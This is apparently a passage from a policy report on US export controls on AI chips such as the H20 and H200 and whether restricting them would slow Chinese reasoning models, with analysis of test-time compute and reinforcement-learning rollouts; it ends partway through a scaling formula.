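# Would restricting inference-optimised AI chips slow frontier reasoning models in China?

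## The chips, the rules and the question

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. The rules classify chips mainly by arithmetic speed, which matters most when a company trains a large model from scratch. Running a finished model depends more on memory speed. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, exploited this difference with the H20, a chip for the Chinese market. It has slow arithmetic and very fast memory, so it is poor for training models but good for running them.

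The difference began to matter more in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model. A reasoning model is a language model that learns in training to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Reasoning models tend to give better answers when they run for longer, and developers also have to run them a great deal during training. Some analysts conclude that the United States should stop selling China chips like the H20, because chips that run models well now also help to improve them. Others think that limited training capacity is mainly what holds Chinese developers back, or that China can supply such chips itself.

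### Making and running a reasoning model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that uses them to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Training means setting the parameters, and inference means running the model without changing them.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer feeds trillions of tokens of existing text through the model. At each token the software compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, then works backwards through the network to find how a small change in each parameter would have reduced the error. By a standard estimate, this takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two for the prediction and four for the backward pass. Because the text already exists, the chips can process thousands of tokens in parallel, which keeps their arithmetic units busy. Pretraining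 therefore benefits from fast arithmetic, and it also benefits from fast links between chips because thousands of them have to share their results.

Reinforcement learning (RL) then turns the pretrained model into one that reasons. The developer gives it a problem with a checkable answer, such as a maths problem or a programming task, and has it generate many attempts, called rollouts. A program or a second model scores them. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the better ones more likely, and the cycle repeats with the updated model. Generating a rollout doesn't change the parameters. It is inference, the same work as answering a customer, even though it happens during training.

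The share of RL that is inference depends on whether one counts arithmetic or time. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six, so generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic if the developer uses every rollout for exactly one update. It can account for far more of the time because of how these models generate text.

Inference has two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt in parallel, much as in pretraining. In decode, it generates the output one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. The chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again at every step, so memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory delivers data, often limits decode speed. For example, if a model fills 80 gigabytes and the chip's memory delivers 4,000 gigabytes a second, the chip can take at most 50 steps a second,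 however fast it does the arithmetic.

Developers partly solve this problem by batching, so that one fetch of the parameters serves many conversations at once. But each conversation needs its own stored record of the text so far, and that record grows with every token. A reasoning model may write many thousands of tokens before it answers. It spends most of its running time in decode, with a large record to read at each step, so it depends more on fast, high-capacity memory than a chatbot that gives short replies.

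Once the model is ready, the developer runs it for customers, and all of that work is inference. Researchers also use inference to test models, compare variants and produce text for training the next model. Test-time compute is the inference used on a single question, whether for a longer chain of reasoning or for several attempts. A company's inference chips therefore do some work that earns revenue and some that helps develop its next model, and often the same machine can do either.

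### Why the H20 got through

An inference-optimised chip is one whose memory is fast or large relative to its arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H20 fits this definition, though Nvidia adapted it from the Hopper generation rather than designing it from scratch to run models. To satisfy an American limit, Nvidia cut the arithmetic speed to roughly a seventh of that of the H100, its main Hopper product. It kept the memory slightly faster than the H100's.

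That limit is based on total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H20 does about 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 2,370. Under the October 2023 criteria, the main threshold was 4,800, with lower thresholds for chips with high performance relative to their silicon area. The H20 was below all of them. The calculation did not include memory bandwidth, so Nvidia did not have to reduce it.

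The officials who wrote those criteria were concerned with deployment as well as training. In its explanation of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, described China as seeking advanced chips for the "development and deployment" of AI models with military uses. Arithmetic speed is a fair proxy for a chip's value in pretraining, but a weak one for its value in deployment and in the part of development that consists of running models.

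### The rules since October 2022

BIS issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. It required a licence for chips that combined high arithmetic speed with fast links to other chips, and Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower links. The second rule followed a year later and took effect on 17 November 2023. It replaced the link-speed test with the thresholds just described, and so covered the A800 and H800. It also extended the licence requirement to many other countries through which chips might travel, and set a presumption of denial for China, meaning that applicants should expect a refusal. The H20 was Nvidia's next product for the Chinese market.

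In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put new controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), among other measures. HBM is the stacked memory beside an AI chip's processor that gives the chip most of its bandwidth. The controls affected Chinese chip designers, who need HBM for their own products. They did not stop sales of the H20, because they excluded memory already built into a finished processor.

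In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. Officials notified the company directly and published no new general threshold. It was the first time they had restricted a finished AI processor because of how fast it moved data. The policy lasted about three months. In July Nvidia said that the government had promised to grant the licences, and in August the White House announced a deal that let Nvidia and its rival AMD sell chips in China if they handed over 15% of the revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate Over AI Chips Race* called the arrangement unusual.

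Attention then moved to the H200, a much stronger chip from the same Hopper generation as the H20. Unlike the H20, it keeps its full arithmetic speed, and its memory is faster. In December 2025, after a summit with the Chinese president Xi Jinping, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if a quarter of the proceeds went to the United States, according to a timeline in ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Some Republicans objected. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a bill that would require notice to Congress before AI chips were sold to adversaries. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) reported that the draft covered any processor at or above the level of the H20, including the H20 itself, which the 2023 thresholds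 had allowed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the change formal on 15 January 2026. For exports from the United States to China and Macau, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below two limits. These are a TPP of 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second across all connections between the processor and its working memory. The H200 and the H20 are both well below the bandwidth limit.

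The rule also caps volume. Its summary limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50% of the volume shipped to customers in the United States. The binding text measures volume in aggregate TPP, from the product's launch to the date of the application. For a single chip model, measuring TPP gives the same ratio as counting chips. Because the total is cumulative, the cap allows more exports of a chip that has sold well in the United States for years, as the H200 has.

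The rule is much less favourable to a chip made for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security also limited the easier review to products already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. Taken literally, the availability test and the cap would allow almost no H20 sales, because the cap is half of the American volume, which is negligible. They also block the approach that produced the H20, which was to design a new chip just under the export-control threshold. Any further H20 sales would presumably depend on the understanding of summer 2025.

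The exporter must also certify that Chinese orders will not delay American ones or take up factory capacity that American customers need. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment. Buyers must screen anyone who rents the chips from them, and military users may not have access. The conditions do not limit civilian buyers to running models, so a Chinese company with a licence could also train models on its H200s. Chips shipped to China from anywhere other than the United States still face the presumption of denial. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the H200, so the chips must first enter the United States, where the government collects its 25% as a tariff, before going on to China.

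All of these rules dealt with where a chip physically goes, so a Chinese company could still rent time on Nvidia chips in, say, Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network did not count as an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 limited this remote access. It is meant to stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipments, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

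A company anywhere in the world now needs a licence to supply controlled chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to firms with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), another law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, either at one site or across linked sites that share their workloads. About 760 H200s would reach that threshold. Like the old chip thresholds, it does not count memory, so it would take some 5,000 chips as slow at arithmetic as the H20 to reach it.

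Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence. Some shipments already in transit have a 30-day grace period, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion to China. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt. Morrison Foerster also note that chip factories must make tighter checks on certain designers' orders, which could affect whether Chinese firms can have their own AI chips made abroad.

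Two days before the rule took effect, Nvidia stopped shipping licensed Hopper data-centre products to China. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, told investors about the halt on 17 November, after sales of $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Kress neither explained the halt nor said whether it was permanent. The Chinese government had by then restricted imports of the H200 to reduce the country's dependence on American technology.

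Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive the week before Kress spoke and returned on 23 November. In written remarks to Congress on 1 December, he again argued for selling to China within limits (ABC News, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026), but Nvidia had not announced a resumption of sales.

Congress may settle the matter. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a set of bills to tighten controls on chip sales to China, which committee members want to attach to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Five days later, a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which included three chip measures. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote on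 it within the week.

### What would count as a delay

A restriction would slow China's frontier reasoning models if the best of them reached a given level of capability, such as a particular score on a hard mathematics test, later than it would have if the United States had sold the chips. The delay is the difference between those two dates. Only one of the dates can ever be observed, because the United States will either sell the chips or refuse.

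The delay caused by a restriction is different from the capability lag, which is the time between an American model reaching a level and a Chinese model reaching it. Suppose an American model reaches a level in January, and the best Chinese model would reach it in June with the chips on sale and in September without them. The restriction causes a three-month delay, but observers see only an eight-month lag. They would see the same lag if the chips had made no difference and Chinese developers were behind for some other reason. A short lag is just as ambiguous, because Chinese models can be very good while a restriction is still delaying them.

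Slower development is also different from slower deployment. A developer with 10,000 inference chips might use 6,000 to serve customers and 4,000 to generate rollouts and run experiments. If it lost 3,000 chips and took the whole loss from customer service, customers would face queues, usage caps or higher prices, but the next model would arrive on schedule. If it took the whole loss from research, customers would notice nothing, but the next model would be late. Complaints about slow service from a Chinese chatbot are therefore weak evidence about the pace of research behind it, and could even mean that the company is protecting its research. Over a longer period, slower deployment can also slow development, because revenue from customers pays for later training.

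For the same reason, a claim that a model has "reached" a level should include the amount of inference used. A developer doesn't need many chips to let a model reason at great length on a few hundred test questions, but it needs far more to offer the same depth of reasoning to millions of people. A record score is therefore good evidence that the model exists, but much weaker evidence of how widely its developer can offer it.

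Refusing to sell the H20 while licensing the H200 would achieve almost nothing, because the H200 computes faster and has better memory. A restriction on inference-optimised chips only makes sense if it also covers stronger chips, and its effect will depend on what Chinese developers can still rent abroad, smuggle in or buy from domestic makers. Even if Washington permits sales, delivery is not guaranteed while Beijing is turning shipments away.

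The answer may also depend on the time frame. A developer that loses access to chips this year has fewer to work with next year, which can only hurt it. Over a longer period, the loss might speed up the growth of China's own chip industry. Huang makes this argument against a complete ban, though Nvidia has money at stake. If he is right, the same restriction could delay Chinese models in 2027 but make those of the 2030s arrive sooner.

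## The argument for restriction and the argument that training capacity matters more

The case for keeping inference-optimised chips out of China took shape in the spring of 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1. In March, Venkat Somala argued in *Ban the H20*, a guest essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, that American controls had focused on training and neglected a growing source of progress. In April, Jason Hausenloy's *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America's AI Edge* urged the government to stop H20 sales to China. The most detailed version, published the same month, was *The H20 Problem* by Tao Burga, Arushi Gupta and Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

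None of these authors sets the argument out in numbered steps, but a ban would delay China's best reasoning models only if four things were true:

1. More inference compute makes models more capable.
2. Chips like the H20 are a material part of China's supply of inference compute.
3. Chinese developers can't replace them in time.
4. The shortage falls on the development of frontier models, and not only on customers.

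If one of these is false, a ban might still be worthwhile, for example to limit military uses of AI, but it wouldn't delay the models.

### What supporters of a ban argue

Both arguments start from the claim that inference makes models more capable. The Institute for Progress points to reinforcement learning, synthetic data (text that one model writes for training another) and the longer reasoning of finished models. Somala describes how these uses could reinforce each other. A reasoning model writes good worked solutions, the developer trains a base model on them, and the better base model becomes a better reasoning model, which writes better solutions. Somala also expected AI agents to take over parts of AI research. A lab with more inference chips could then run more agents at once and test more ideas, though this was mostly a forecast in early 2025.

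Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) distinguishes inference during deployment from inference during training. A shortage of chips delays the next model mainly if the gain comes from inference during training. One training technique that Ord mentions is iterated distillation and amplification. The developer runs a model at length to get better answers than it would give quickly, trains it to give those answers quickly, and starts again from the improved model. Each round uses a lot of inference before any customer sees the result.

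The Institute for Progress estimated in April 2025 that China already had about a million H20s. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered roughly 1.3 million more, for at least $16 billion. The institute describes the order as more than six times the size of Colossus, the xAI data centre in Tennessee that was then the world's largest AI cluster. That comparison counts chips, and Colossus used H100s, which do arithmetic much faster than H20s. The whole order would only have matched Colossus in arithmetic speed, which matters for pretraining, but it would have had nearly eight times the memory bandwidth, which matters for decode.

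*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, similarly estimates that the January 2026 rule would allow sales of about 890,000 H200-class chips. These would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 level, and its inference capacity by even more. But the H200 is also a good training chip, so the estimate is evidence for restricting strong chips in general and weaker evidence about chips that are only good at inference.

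Supporters then have to show that Chinese chips couldn't fill the gap. The Institute for Progress put the inference performance of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip at the time, at about 60% of the H100's, and the H20's at 20% above the H100's. On those figures, two 910Cs would replace one H20. The institute also estimated that Huawei had stockpiled enough parts for only about a million 910Cs, and that some of those parts came from TSMC through shell companies, in breach of the controls. A million 910Cs would replace half a million H20s, less than 40% of that single order.

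Memory was the other constraint. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim noted in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) that selling H20s undermines the controls on high-bandwidth memory, because every H20 includes a large amount of it.

Supporters disagree most about whether the shortage would hold back frontier models. In July 2025, twenty former officials and policy specialists wrote a letter to the commerce secretary, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published. They called the H20 "a potent accelerator of China's frontier AI capabilities" and predicted that China's next generation of frontier models would depend on it. *The H20 Problem* was their source for the chip's inference performance, and Fist was among the signatories, so the letter shows wider support for the argument but adds little new evidence.

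Hausenloy also wanted a ban, but for a different reason. H20s would "not necessarily" help China develop more advanced models, Hausenloy wrote, but they would let it serve more users and run more agents with the models it had. *Back to the Future*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, took a similar view, describing inference for deployment across the economy as a second bottleneck, arguably more pressing than training. Both could be right about deployment even if restricting the chips did not delay any frontier models.

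Lin and Heim come closer to explaining how a compute shortage would slow frontier development. They compare training a model to a chemical experiment, in which the developer tries many mixtures and discards most of them. On their account, a developer with less compute can try fewer mixtures in the same time, so it needs longer to work out what the final training run should be, even if it has enough compute for that run. The argument is plausible, but neither they nor the Institute for Progress had figures from inside a Chinese lab on how much of its inference capacity went to such experiments.

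Part of the argument for restriction is that a ban might speed up American development, because the H20 uses memory and factory capacity that could go into chips for American companies. This would increase China's capability lag even if it didn't delay any Chinese model.

### What opponents argue, and the best replies

Anton Leicht, in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, reconstructs the best argument for selling the chips, without endorsing it. The technical part is that the H20 is good for running and improving existing models, but a country with only H20s could not build a competitive frontier model. Reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model, so a weak base model limits what extra rollouts can achieve. This is an objection to the claim that inference raises capability, or at least that it can do so without more pretraining. Leicht concedes that reinforcement learning has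 blurred the line between training and inference.

The best reply is that Chinese developers have other chips besides H20s. They bought large numbers of A100s, A800s and H800s before the export rules covered them, and DeepSeek reported training V3, the base model for R1, on H800s. The question is then how much further a lab with a good base model and some training chips could get with extra inference chips, which Leicht's thought experiment doesn't address.

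H20s may also be able to pretrain a large model. The Institute for Progress paper argues that Tencent probably used them to train Hunyuan-Large, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. It calculates that 2,700 H20s would need four to nine months to do this. If larger clusters worked equally well, 27,000 could do it in two to four weeks, but a training run a hundred times bigger would need 270,000 H20s for four to nine months. The evidence about Tencent is indirect, since its published instructions mention H20s only for fine-tuning, a much smaller job than pretraining. Still, the calculation suggests that H20s can pretrain a large model, though slowly and expensively, and the paper accepts that the H100 is much better at it.

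A more general reply is that chips are partly interchangeable. If a lab gets H20s, it can use them to serve its customers and free its better chips for training. Analysts call this the total compute view, because it treats a country's whole stock of chips as one pool. Leicht answers that limiting total compute would amount to limiting Chinese economic growth, given how widely China plans to use AI, and might provoke Beijing into drastic action. This objection, like most of Leicht's essay, is about strategy. It may be a good reason not to adopt the policy, but it doesn't show that the policy would fail to slow Chinese models.

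The total compute view has since gained support. In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) accept that the Trump administration will sell chips and propose managing the ratio of American to Chinese compute, which they put at roughly 10 to 1. They would allow sales only of chips about as good as those China already makes in quantity, and would cap the number sold.

Other opponents say that the H20 is too weak to matter, disputing the claim that such chips are a material part of China's supply. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, called it a "heavily deprecated chip", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision to Allow H20* (2025). John Moolenaar, the chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, replied in a July 2025 letter that officials should instead compare the H20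 with the chips that China can produce at scale, since an old American chip can still be far better than those.

Smuggling strengthens the opponents' objection. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. The more of these chips Chinese developers have, the smaller the share of their compute that a ban on weaker chips would remove. But developers gain less from smuggled chips if they have to use them to serve customers because they can't buy H20s.

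Whether domestic chips can replace Nvidia's is harder to settle. Nvidia has said that China has "ample supply of domestic chips to meet its needs", quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia responds to claim China is urging local companies to avoid Nvidia*. The company was denying that the Chinese government or military would rely on the H20, so the remark is weak evidence about AI labs. President Trump claimed more broadly that Huawei already had a similar chip. Heim answered both points in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, an August 2025 discussion with the historian Chris Miller. American officials expected Huawei to make about 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while Nvidia was projected to sell China a million H20s. Heim thought quantity mattered much more than quality, and took China's orders for H20s as a sign that domestic supply was short.

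But supporters of a ban disagree about Huawei's capacity. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Heim estimated that the silicon TSMC had made for Huawei could provide as much computing power as about a million H100s if Huawei turned it into finished chips. Phillips-Robins and Tan cite an outside estimate of about 800,000 Ascend chips for 2025, four times the official figure. If the higher numbers are right, the objection that Huawei could replace the restricted chips becomes much more serious.

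Somala supported the ban but provides some of the best evidence for this objection. Chips lose their value for inference slowly because memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. Somala suggests that a chip one generation old might deliver 60 to 70% of the inference performance of a current one. China also had many small, disconnected groups of chips left over from a boom in 2023. These groups were poorly suited to pretraining, but each can run a model for customers on its own. Somala responds that this is a reason to act early, because every H20 sold will be useful for years and a late ban would leave a large stock in place.

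Somala also thought that efficient software could make up for missing hardware. If controls left China with a fifteenth of the United States' hardware, but its models ran 30 times as efficiently, it could do twice as much inference as the United States. The efficiency figure comes from comparing R1 with OpenAI's o1. Lin and Heim at RAND doubted that R1's low price showed a real advantage, since DeepSeek's margins may have been thin, and they expected American companies to use the same discoveries. Even if better software makes every chip do 30 times as much, a lab that loses a third of its chips still loses a third of its output.

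Chinese companies can also rent chips instead of owning them. Heim proposed renting H20s to them rather than selling, because the United States could later cut off access. Renting was legal then, but the remote-access rule of November 2026 now restricts it, so the possibility of renting is a weaker objection to a ban than it was.

Several critics argue mainly about the long run. Leicht expects Chinese production to meet demand eventually, whatever the United States does, which leaves "a few transient years" in which exports matter. Jason Hsu, in *Trump's H200 Chip Shift Exposes Real Battleground*, thinks that denying China a class of chips brings only "short-term friction". A few years of friction would still be a long delay in this field. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) makes Huang's argument that scarcity strengthens Chinese chipmakers,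 which could be true even if restrictions slow model development in the meantime.

"H20 export controls didn't slow China," Nvidia wrote in August 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn't stop China's AI progress* (2025). The company linked to an article by Aaron Ginn, a co-founder of the computing company Hydra Host, who pointed out that Chinese AI had kept advancing between April and July, when the government had stopped the sales. But that was only three months, and Chinese developers kept the H20s they already had. Somala expected controls to take one or two years to have their full effect. Nvidia's claim also needs a comparison with what Chinese developers would have released if sales had continued, and Ginn doesn't offer one.

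On the opposing side, Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* uses evidence from a longer period. It estimates that the lag between American and Chinese models fell from 12 to 14 months to two to three months while the controls grew stricter. The longer period makes this trend harder to dismiss as a matter of timing. But Nvidia could legally sell the H20 for much of that period, so the trend doesn't show what a lasting ban on the chip would do.

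Heim, who supports the controls, poses the most serious challenge to the idea that a shortage would hold back frontier models. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*, Heim compares compute to production lines in a factory. A company with few lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many products or sell them widely. Even American companies used only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. A Chinese lab could therefore lose many chips and still protect its most important project by cutting the compute available to customers and lesser projects.

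Lin and Heim's point about experiments is the best reply to this. The fraction spent on the final run leaves out the failed attempts and small tests that led to it, which also need chips. But the reply works only if a lab short of chips takes them from experiments, and it might prefer to take them from customers.

### Sharing out a shortage

A simple example shows how much depends on that choice. Suppose a lab has 100 units of training chips and 60 units of inference chips, where a unit is the amount of hardware that can do a fixed amount of inference. Customers use 80 units. The remaining 80 are available for research, which here includes training, rollouts and experiments. Then a ban takes away all 60 units of inference chips. (A real ban on sales would leave the lab with the chips it already had, so the 60 are better thought of as chips it would otherwise have bought.)

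| What happens | Units available | Units for customers | Units for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 160 | 80 | 80 |
| Ban, and the lab keeps serving everyone | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Ban, domestic chips replace 40 units, and the lab keeps serving everyone | 140 | 80 | 60 |
| Ban, no replacement, and the lab cuts service to 20 units | 100 | 20 | 80 |

The ban removes the same 60 units each time, yet research can lose three-quarters of its compute, a quarter of it or none.

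The example also weakens the argument that only training capacity matters. Before the ban, the lab could serve its customers with all 60 inference units and 20 units of training chips, which left 80 units of training chips for research. Without the inference chips, it needs 80 units of training chips to serve the same customers, and only 20 remain for research. The lab has lost most of its usable training capacity, although the ban restricted no training chips. This would be true even if inference did nothing to improve models.

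If a lab uses inference chips only to serve customers, domestic replacements don't have to be good at research. If Huawei chips are awkward to train on but can run a finished model, the lab can serve customers with the 40 domestic units and 40 units of training chips, and keep 60 units of training chips for research. Replacement is therefore easier than a comparison of training performance would suggest. However, the lab would need a lot of chips. If the 60 lost units were 60,000 H20s, the 40 replacement units would be about 80,000 Ascend 910Cs, based on the Institute for Progress's figures.

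In the table, cutting service fully protects research, but the lab then supplies only a quarter of what its customers were using. It would lose revenue, and probably some of the customers for good. A lab with a rich parent company or patient investors could bear that longer than one that pays for its research out of sales. If the lab kept serving everyone, it would have 20 units left. It could still do a final training run that needed 20 units, as Heim's factory comparison suggests, but it would have nothing left for experiments during the run.

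## Experiments on how inference compute improves reasoning models

A ban on inference-optimised chips could delay China's best models only if more inference compute makes models more capable. Of the four conditions, this is the easiest to test, because researchers can give the same model different amounts of compute and compare its scores. A lab can use extra inference compute to run a finished model for longer, which improves its answers. It can also use it to build its next model, by generating rollouts for reinforcement learning, writing training data or running research agents. The evidence is strongest for longer reasoning and reinforcement learning, and weakest for research agents.

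### Running a finished model for longer

The simplest way to use more inference compute on a question is to let the model write a longer chain of reasoning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes budget forcing, a method of controlling the length, for s1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. If the model reaches its limit, the software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model has to answer. If the model is about to stop too early, the software replaces the marker with the word "Wait", which prompts it to continue. The model's scores rose as the software made it reason for longer.

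Another way to use more inference compute is to have the model make several separate attempts. In majority voting, the software takes the most common final answer. This helps when the right answer comes up more often than any single wrong one. A program or a second model can instead select the best attempt, for example by running each piece of code against tests. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also describes search, in which the software scores unfinished chains of reasoning and uses more compute on the promising ones.

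OpenAI published the best-known results in September 2024, when it released o1. Two charts showed the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rising with compute, one for reinforcement learning compute and the other for test-time compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord reads the test-time chart as showing a rise from about 20% to 80% for 100 times the compute.

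The rise was roughly logarithmic, which means that multiplying compute by a given factor adds about the same number of points wherever one starts. A hundredfold increase is about 6.6 doublings, so 60 points come to about 9 points per doubling. Each halving costs the same 9 points. If a model scores 80% with its full budget, the curve implies the following:

| Share of the full inference budget | Score |
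|---|---|
| 100% | 80% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 25% | 62% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 20% |

Losing a third of the compute budget would lower the score by only about 5 points. Because the curve is logarithmic, a moderate shortage of chips would set a lab back only moderately, but a lab far behind in compute can't catch up with a small purchase.

Ord found about the same slope for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on another set of AIME questions, and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract puzzles. Scores for some other combinations of model, method and test levelled off below 80%. Snell and colleagues reported in 2024 that a small model could beat a larger one on difficult reasoning tasks if it divided its test-time compute well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that cites this result, adds that such gains depend on the task and on the method of searching or checking.

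Later experiments found clearer limits. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested s1-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 60 AIME problems, with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. With 500 tokens, the R1 version scored 28.2% and s1-32B 24.8%. Extra tokens helped less as the budget grew, and scores fell after peaking at 12,000 tokens. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that longer reasoning helped models that process images on reasoning tasks, but could make them worse at perceiving what was in the picture.

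The gains from majority voting also level off. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning models, reports that R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, scored 77.9% on AIME 2024 with one attempt per question and 86.7% with majority voting. If the vote used 16 attempts, as in the paper's chart of the training run, gaining those 9 points took 16 times the inference compute, or about 2 points per doubling. A better way of choosing among answers can help. *Claim-Level Reliability Assessment for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) tested a method that tries to refute individual claims in each solution instead of just counting answers. In several tests, its scores kept improving with more compute after majority voting had levelled off. The method helped less where the model was already close to the maximum score.

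The amount of inference needed for a given result also falls quickly. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives an example. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, a Chinese lab with half the chips could soon reach its old target, but the frontier keeps advancing, and American labs benefit from many of the same savings.

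Test-time compute makes models better at hard problems with definite answers. But running a test takes little compute. Sixty problems at 16,000 tokens each use less than a million tokens, so a compute shortage would mostly limit how many customers could use the model at its best. Test-time compute also complicates comparisons between countries, because *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) found that one model can beat another at a small token budget and lose to it at a large one.

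### Generating rollouts for reinforcement learning

Training a model with reinforcement learning takes far more inference than testing it does. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper describes how R1-Zero was trained. In each round, the current model made 16 attempts at each of 512 problems, producing 8,192 rollouts. Each rollout could run to 32,768 tokens, or to 65,536 in the last part of the training. A program then checked the final answers to maths problems, ran code against tests, and gave credit for putting the reasoning in the required format.

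The training software compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. It takes the attempt's score, subtracts the average of the 16 scores and divides by their standard deviation:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, and the other 12 score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The software adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. To keep training stable, it limits how much one update can change the model and penalises the model for moving too far from an earlier copy. It makes 16 updates, each using a different sixteenth of the rollouts, and then the updated model generates another 8,192 rollouts.

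If all 16 attempts at a problem get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. A lab can therefore save inference by choosing problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current model.

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training updates, without any human-written solutions to imitate. The model made about 5.3 million attempts at problems during training, and later attempts took more inference than early ones because its answers grew longer. A thorough test on AIME 2024, with 64 attempts at each of the 30 questions, takes 1,920 attempts, so training used about 2,800 times as many.

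Even so, the R1-Zero run was small by the standards of frontier training. DeepSeek used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. R1 itself took another 41,000, and preparing its training data took 5,000. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the total was $294,000, excluding the base model, DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek's trial runs on A100s with a smaller model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of the compute for pretraining. In early 2025, then, a lab that already had a good base model could make a leading reasoning model with a few hundred chips in under two weeks, and a shortage of H20s would hardly have prevented it.

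But labs have since used much more compute for reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. According to Ord, a chart from xAI suggests that Grok 4 used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. If Chinese labs have to do the same, rollouts will be a much larger part of their costs than they were for R1.

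How much a lab loses by generating fewer rollouts depends on how scores rise with reinforcement learning compute. Khatri and colleagues, most of them at Meta, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours measuring this. They trained models on maths problems and tested them at intervals on 1,000 problems they had held back. The results fitted an S-shaped curve:

score gained = greatest possible gain × 1 ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

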